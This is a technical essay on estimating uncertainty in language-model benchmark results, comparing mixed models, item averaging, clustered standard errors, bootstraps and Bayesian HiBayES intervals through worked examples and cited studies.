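Kuhn and Couch give a 95% interval of 0.92 to 3.26 for Claude's odds ratio, but it appears to be a 90% interval. The log-odds estimate of 0.548 and its p-value of 0.156 imply a standard error of 0.386, which is consistent with the overall p-value of 0.27. With that standard error, a 95% interval would run from about 0.81 to 3.69. Their Bayesian version gives a 92.3% probability that Claude is better than GPT-4.1, which sounds more encouraging but is almost exactly what a two-sided p-value of 0.156 implies.

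The uncertainty is probably even larger for a claim about new R questions, because Kuhn and Couch's minimal model leaves out the question-by-model term, `(1 | id:LLM)`. In a linear model, omitting an interaction at least increases the estimated residual variance. This can't happen in ordinal and logistic models, because their residual variance is fixed.

The choice of random effects is otherwise much the same as in a linear model. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) fits ordinal models to language models' ratings of moral dilemmas and compares three versions: one with an intercept for each dilemma, one that adds a slope over repetitions, and one with crossed intercepts for dilemmas and repetitions. A likelihood ratio test can compare either of the larger versions with the simplest one, but it can't compare the larger two with each other because neither is a special case of the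 other.

An evaluation can also use different statistical models for different outcomes. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tests whether written explanations help with judging a prediction. It fits a logistic mixed model to whether each judgment was correct and an ordinal mixed model to confidence ratings from 1 to 5. Kuhn and Couch suggest beta regression for scores between 0% and 100%, and the Bradley–Terry model for rankings.

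An ordinal model would also have suited the eight developers' five-point productivity ratings. It could have used the raw ratings, with a random intercept to let generous raters pass every threshold more easily. But a random intercept moves all of a person's thresholds in the same direction, so the model would not have handled someone who avoided both ends of the scale. Language-model judges often cluster their ratings near the middle in this way, and some may do so more than others, in which case an ordinal model would need separate thresholds for each judge.

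## Mixed models compared with simpler error estimates

An evaluator can also get a standard error by averaging or resampling the scores, without fitting a model. For the simplest designs, these methods agree almost exactly with a linear mixed model, so the mixed model's extra assumptions are justified only if it improves on these methods for more complex designs.

### Four items, five repeats

Suppose a language model answers four items five times each.

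| Item | Right answers | Item average | Distance from the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| C | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| D | 0 of 5 | 0.0 | −0.6 |

The overall average is 0.6. An analyst who treats the 20 scores as independent gets a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/20), or 0.11.

**Item averaging** replaces each item's five scores with their average and treats the four averages as the data. Their sample variance is (0.16 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.36)/3 = 0.187, so the standard error is √(0.187/4), or 0.216.

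**Clustered standard errors** keep all 20 scores but allow scores in the same cluster, here an item, to be correlated. The analyst subtracts the overall average from every score and adds up the differences within each item, which gives 2, 1, 0 and −3. Squaring these totals, adding them and dividing by the square of the number of scores gives the squared standard error, (4 + 1 + 0 + 9)/20² = 0.035, so the standard error is 0.187.

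**The cluster bootstrap** draws four items at random with replacement and keeps all five scores for each. One draw might contain item A twice and leave out item D. The analyst computes the average score, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the standard deviation of the averages, which is also about 0.187.

The linear mixed model, `score ~ 1 + (1 | item)`, estimates a residual variance of 0.125 and an item variance of 0.162. The squared standard error is 0.162/4 + 0.125/20 = 0.0467, so the standard error is 0.216, the same as with item averaging.

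The two agree in any balanced design where items are the only random factor. Let S² be the sample variance of the N item averages, with R repeats each. The item mean square is R × S², so the model estimates the item variance as S² − residual/R. Its squared standard error is then

(S² − residual/R)/N + residual/(NR) = S²/N

which is the formula for item averaging. The only exception is a singular fit, where the estimated item variance stops at zero and the mixed model gives a larger standard error. Clustering and the bootstrap give squared standard errors that are smaller by a factor of (N − 1)/N. This is a quarter of the variance with four items, but negligible with 200.

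### Miller's error bars and an objection

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) brought several of these methods together for language-model evaluations when most benchmark results were reported without error bars. Miller recommended averaging repeated answers to each item, clustering standard errors when questions are related, and comparing two models by their differences on each item. Miller considered bootstrapping unnecessary for a plain average.

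The paper also includes a formula for planning. To detect a difference of δ between two models with 80% power at the 5% level, an evaluation needs about

N = 7.85 × (variance of the true item differences + repeat noise of A/R + repeat noise of B/R)/δ²

items. If the true differences have a variance of 1/9 and there is no repeat noise, detecting three percentage points takes 969 items. This is a decision study for items and repeats, although Miller did not use the term.

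Kuhn and Couch call the paper "not wrong statistically" but "very myopic". They object that it derives separate large-sample formulas for cases that regression models have covered for decades. Regression can also handle graded answers, several raters and versions nested in model families.

They are right about the range of regression models, but that flexibility also makes it easier to omit a term. Their ordinal model, for example, leaves out the question-by-model interaction, which Miller's item-by-item differences include automatically. Scoring the three grades as 0, 0.5 and 1 and comparing item averages would have represented the grades less precisely, but it would have given a more defensible standard error for new questions.

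### Questions that share a source

Items themselves often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. The cluster is then the passage, and both clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap work as before. Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error |
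|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

If each cluster has m questions and scores in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ, clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect. MGSM has ten translations of each question, so the increase in its standard error implies a ρ of about 0.28.

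MGSM also illustrates a limit of clustering by one factor. Its questions and languages are crossed, meaning that each question appears in every language. Standard errors clustered by question account for the uncertainty from sampling new questions in the same ten languages, but not from sampling new languages.

A wider interval doesn't always change the conclusion. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares 1,200 pairs of research proposals written by language models. The pairs fall into 200 groups, and those in the same group share a set of background papers. Resampling whole groups instead of single pairs made the intervals 11–27% wider, but the models' ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

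Clustered methods work less well when there are few clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the cluster bootstrap on two benchmarks with known sources: GSM-Symbolic, which generates school mathematics problems from templates, and SWE-bench Verified, which takes programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Qiu kept the number of problems fixed but drew them from fewer sources.

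| Benchmark | Sources × problems from each | Coverage of 95% cluster bootstrap intervals |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 50 × 2 | 97% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 20 × 5 | 93% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 10 × 10 | 85% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 8 × 5 | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4 × 10 | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2 × 20 | 53% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 × 40 | 0% |

With one repository, every resample contains the same 40 tasks, so the interval has no width. A mixed model cannot estimate the variance between repositories from one repository either.

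The bootstrap can be erratic when there are few clusters and the outcome is rare. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a test of harmful answers on 20 items gave p = 0.025 with the usual large-sample method and p = 0.18 with a cluster bootstrap. The effect had the same sign in 99.5% of the resamples, but some resamples contained almost no variation in harmful answers, which made their standard errors unstable. The paper relies mainly on the p-value of 0.025, but the large-sample approximation behind it may also be inaccurate with only 20 items, so the evidence is weaker than that value suggests.

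### Resampling seeds and items together

A claim about a training method has to allow for new training seeds as well as new items. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 checkpoints of the language model BERT from different seeds and proposed the Multi-Bootstrap for analysing them:

1. Draw as many seeds as there are in the study, with replacement.
2. Separately draw a full set of items, with replacement.
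3. Compute the result from the drawn seeds' scores on the drawn items.
4. Repeat this many times (they used 1,000) and measure the spread.

When comparing two methods, the analyst uses the same drawn items for both, and the same drawn seeds if both methods start from the same checkpoints.

Sellam and colleagues used the procedure to study gender bias. They measured bias as the correlation, across 60 occupations, between how strongly a model links an occupation with one gender and the occupation's real gender balance. They compared two ways of training on text with swapped pronouns. The correlation was 0.256 when they trained existing checkpoints further and 0.192 when they trained new ones from scratch. The p-value for the difference was 0.005 when they resampled only seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both.

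A mixed model with crossed random effects for seeds and items would account for the same sources of variance in an average score, but this bias measure is a correlation across items, and a mixed model doesn't directly give a standard error for it. A bootstrap works for almost any statistic the analyst can recompute.

The Multi-Bootstrap's standard errors for an average are approximate. Each score's weight in a resample is the number of times its seed was drawn multiplied by the number of times its item was drawn. Both counts have a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1, so their product has a variance of about 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. The procedure therefore counts the noise in single scores, and any seed-by-item interaction, about three times. With many seeds and items, this part of the variance is small.

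An evaluator could resample prompt wordings and items in the same way. With 200 items, five wordings and the variances used earlier, the prompt term would be a fifth too small, and the interaction and noise would be 2.6 times as large as they should be. The standard error would be 0.031 instead of the correct 0.029.

### HiBayES and what its priors add

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, offer a Bayesian version of the mixed model, together with software. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. Their simplest example estimates how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet does in two domains, coding and reasoning. The number of right answers in each domain follows a binomial distribution, and the domain's log-odds of success come from a normal distribution:

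log-odds of domain j ~ Normal(overall mean, σ)

The overall mean and σ have prior distributions of their own. The software combines these with the data to draw thousands of plausible values for each quantity. An interval that contains 95% of a quantity's values is a 95% credible interval.

The Bayesian estimates were 47% for coding, with a 95% interval of 44–49%, and 84% for reasoning, with a 95% interval of 83–85%. Ordinary 95% intervals for the same 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning answers would be almost identical, at 44–50% and 83–85%. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that conventional error bars are too narrow, but the conventional bars they plot beside the Bayesian intervals show one standard error, which covers only about 68%.

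A second example compares two language models on the same four benchmarks, using only the number of correct answers on each. The analysis has no term for individual questions, so, like the unpaired t-tests it is compared with, it can't use the fact that both models answered the same ones.

Priors matter more when data are scarce. The UK AI Security Institute's summary for general readers, *HiBayES*, stresses that a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars, and the HiBayES paper recommends the framework for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. If a model solves all 20 items in an evaluation, for instance, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. A uniform prior on the success rate, which has the same effect as adding one right and one wrong answer, gives a 95% interval of 84% to 99.9%.

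Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested such intervals on simulated evaluations. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% intervals had 92.5% coverage, and with fewer questions both ordinary and clustered intervals did badly. Bayesian intervals, which they recommend and supply software for, did well. In the simplest test, they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumed, which guarantees good average coverage, but they also tried other distributions. The Wilson interval, an older formula without a prior, did well too, so a small set of independent items is not in itself a reason to use a Bayesian model.

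HiBayES adds partial pooling, which moves the estimate for a small group towards those of similar groups. How far it moves depends on the prior for σ. The two-domain example uses a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, which makes a σ above 0.2 unlikely. If σ is 0.1, the overall mean counts as much as 400 answers from a domain with a 50% success rate, so a domain's own 20 answers would get a weight of about 5%. If the 47% and 84% had come from 20 answers each, the model would have shrunk the 37-point gap to roughly two points.

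Assuming that groups are similar may be sensible when they really are alike, such as paraphrases of one task, but the full data show that it would be badly wrong for coding and reasoning. With fewer than 20 data points per group, the result can depend more on this assumption than on the answers. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the priors before fitting, and an evaluator should also refit with a much wider prior for σ. They declare two models equivalent when one interval lies entirely inside the other, which is risky with small samples because a very wide interval can contain almost any other.

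The third example supports the framework better. It covers 11,650 answers by four language models to GAIA, a benchmark of 165 agent tasks, with 789 to 4,664 answers per model. Most tasks were either always or never solved. A beta-binomial model fitted this pattern better than a plain binomial one.

### Repeated prompts in a medical study

In *Establishing best practices in large language model research* (2024), published in the medical informatics journal JAMIA, Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on bias in peer review. GPT-3.5 had judged 30 medical abstracts, each paired with 30 universities in three tiers of prestige. Each pairing was run 250 times, giving 225,000 decisions. The acceptance rates were 38.4% for top-tier universities, 37.5% for the middle tier and 36.7% for the lowest.

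| Comparison with the middle tier | Odds ratio, ignoring correlation | Odds ratio, random effects |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 1.04 (p < 0.001) | 1.07 (p = 0.27) |
| Lowest tier | 0.97 (p = 0.002) | 0.94 (p = 0.36) |

The random-effects model was logistic, with terms for abstracts and universities. Decisions on the same pairing had a correlation of 0.69, so Gallo and colleagues calculated that 250 repeats were equivalent to only 250/(1 + 249 × 0.69), or 1.45, independent decisions.

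That figure applies to an average acceptance rate. It overstates the loss for the comparison between tiers, because every abstract appeared with every university, so differences in quality between abstracts largely cancelled. Judging by the p-values, the test statistic for the top tier fell from about 3.6 to 1.1, as if the sample had shrunk by a factor of about 11 rather than 170.

The researchers who ran the original experiment had replied to earlier criticism by saying that repeated answers might count as independent samples. That is reasonable for a claim about these 30 abstracts and 30 universities, since each call is a fresh draw. But with only ten universities per tier, the data do not establish that GPT-3.5 favours prestigious universities in general.

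The reanalysis is strong evidence against ignoring the grouping, but it doesn't compare mixed models with a simpler valid method. An analyst could have averaged the decisions for each university and compared ten averages per tier, which would probably have led to the same conclusion.

### NIST's three intervals

NIST compared a mixed model with valid simpler methods, using 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. Its announcement shows the results for GPQA-Diamond. All three methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy (performance on similar questions, not just those in the benchmark). The intervals were widest for a simple average over the questions, narrower for item averaging with several trials per question, and narrowest for a logistic mixed model.

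On balanced data, a linear mixed model would only match item averaging, so the further gain probably comes from the logistic model's extra assumptions. A fit to all 22 models can assume that question difficulty follows one normal distribution on the log-odds scale, and estimate that distribution from all the models' answers. The average accuracy then depends on a few well-estimated parameters. Keller and colleagues also report correct estimates in simulations, but the announcement says this requires a well-specified model. Tasks like those in GAIA, which models nearly always or never solve, would be a harder test of the assumption that difficulty is normally distributed.

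### The 2026 comparison of four methods

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, compares naive intervals, a bootstrap over items, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models on question-answering benchmarks and an agent benchmark. It reports that ignoring the grouping biased the estimates. It also reports that when the amount of data on the agent benchmark was varied, the Bayesian estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the change than those from the cluster bootstrap.

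The Bayesian models in the comparison are part of HiBayES, and the programme of the workshop, ICML's *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems* (2026), lists the five HiBayES developers as a team of presenters. Their involvement doesn't make the results wrong, but the choice of measures affects what the results show. Priors make estimates more stable in small samples whether or not they are accurate, so the fourfold difference is partly a result of using priors. A bootstrap of an average stays centred on the ordinary average, so the reported bias may reflect a different target, such as weighting all domains equally instead of all items. A simulation with known true values would be better evidence.

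### When the extra assumptions pay

For one language model, or two compared on the same few hundred items with equal numbers of repeats, item averaging is enough and harder to get wrong. A mixed model is more useful when models have attempted different items. Suppose model A scores 90% on 100 easy items and 50% on 100 hard ones, while model B attempted only the hard items and scored 55%. The raw averages put A ahead by 15 points, although B did better on the hard items. With two models, an analyst can compare scores on the shared items. With dozens of models and results for only a few percent of the combinations, as in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, there may be no useful set of shared items, but a mixed model can compare models indirectly through their partial overlaps.

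Unequal numbers of repeats are a weaker reason to use a mixed model. If an evaluator runs A's easy items once and its hard items five times, pooling all answers gives 57%, while averaging by item gives the correct 70%. A mixed model with the variances used earlier gives about 67%, because it puts more weight on items with more repeats and assumes that the number of repeats is unrelated to difficulty.

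Having several crossed factors is a stronger reason to use a mixed model. With 200 items, five prompt wordings and one repeat, averaging by item leaves out the prompt term and gives a standard error of 0.026, while the crossed model gives 0.029. Adding judges or training seeds as factors would widen the gap. Mixed models also make it easier to test several predictors and their interactions together. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) uses a logistic mixed model to test whether the effect of five kinds of pressure on a model depends on the turn setting. For the intervals around the plain rates, it uses a cluster bootstrap over items instead.

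Complex fits can fail, and discarding the failures may bias the results. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reanalyzes GSM-Symbolic with logistic mixed models. It drops bootstrap fits that produce convergence warnings but reports how many succeeded, so readers can at least judge the risk of bias.

Planning the next study requires separate variance components, which a single standard error doesn't provide. Qiu estimated the correlation within templates from 15 original questions and their variants, then predicted that concentrating 100 other problems on ten templates would multiply the standard deviation of the score by 3.49, close to the measured 3.52. The prediction needed a correction for the limited pool of templates; without it, the plain design-effect formula gave values 13–21% too low. For SWE-bench Verified, the public results of ten earlier systems were enough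 to plan the evaluation of a typical new one.

Estimates from earlier data can also correct intervals when the new evaluation has too few sources. Qiu multiplied the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), using ρ from the pilot, and coverage on the concentrated designs rose to between 93% and 98%, even with a single repository. The correction worked less well for pass@16, where coverage was 76% with ten templates.
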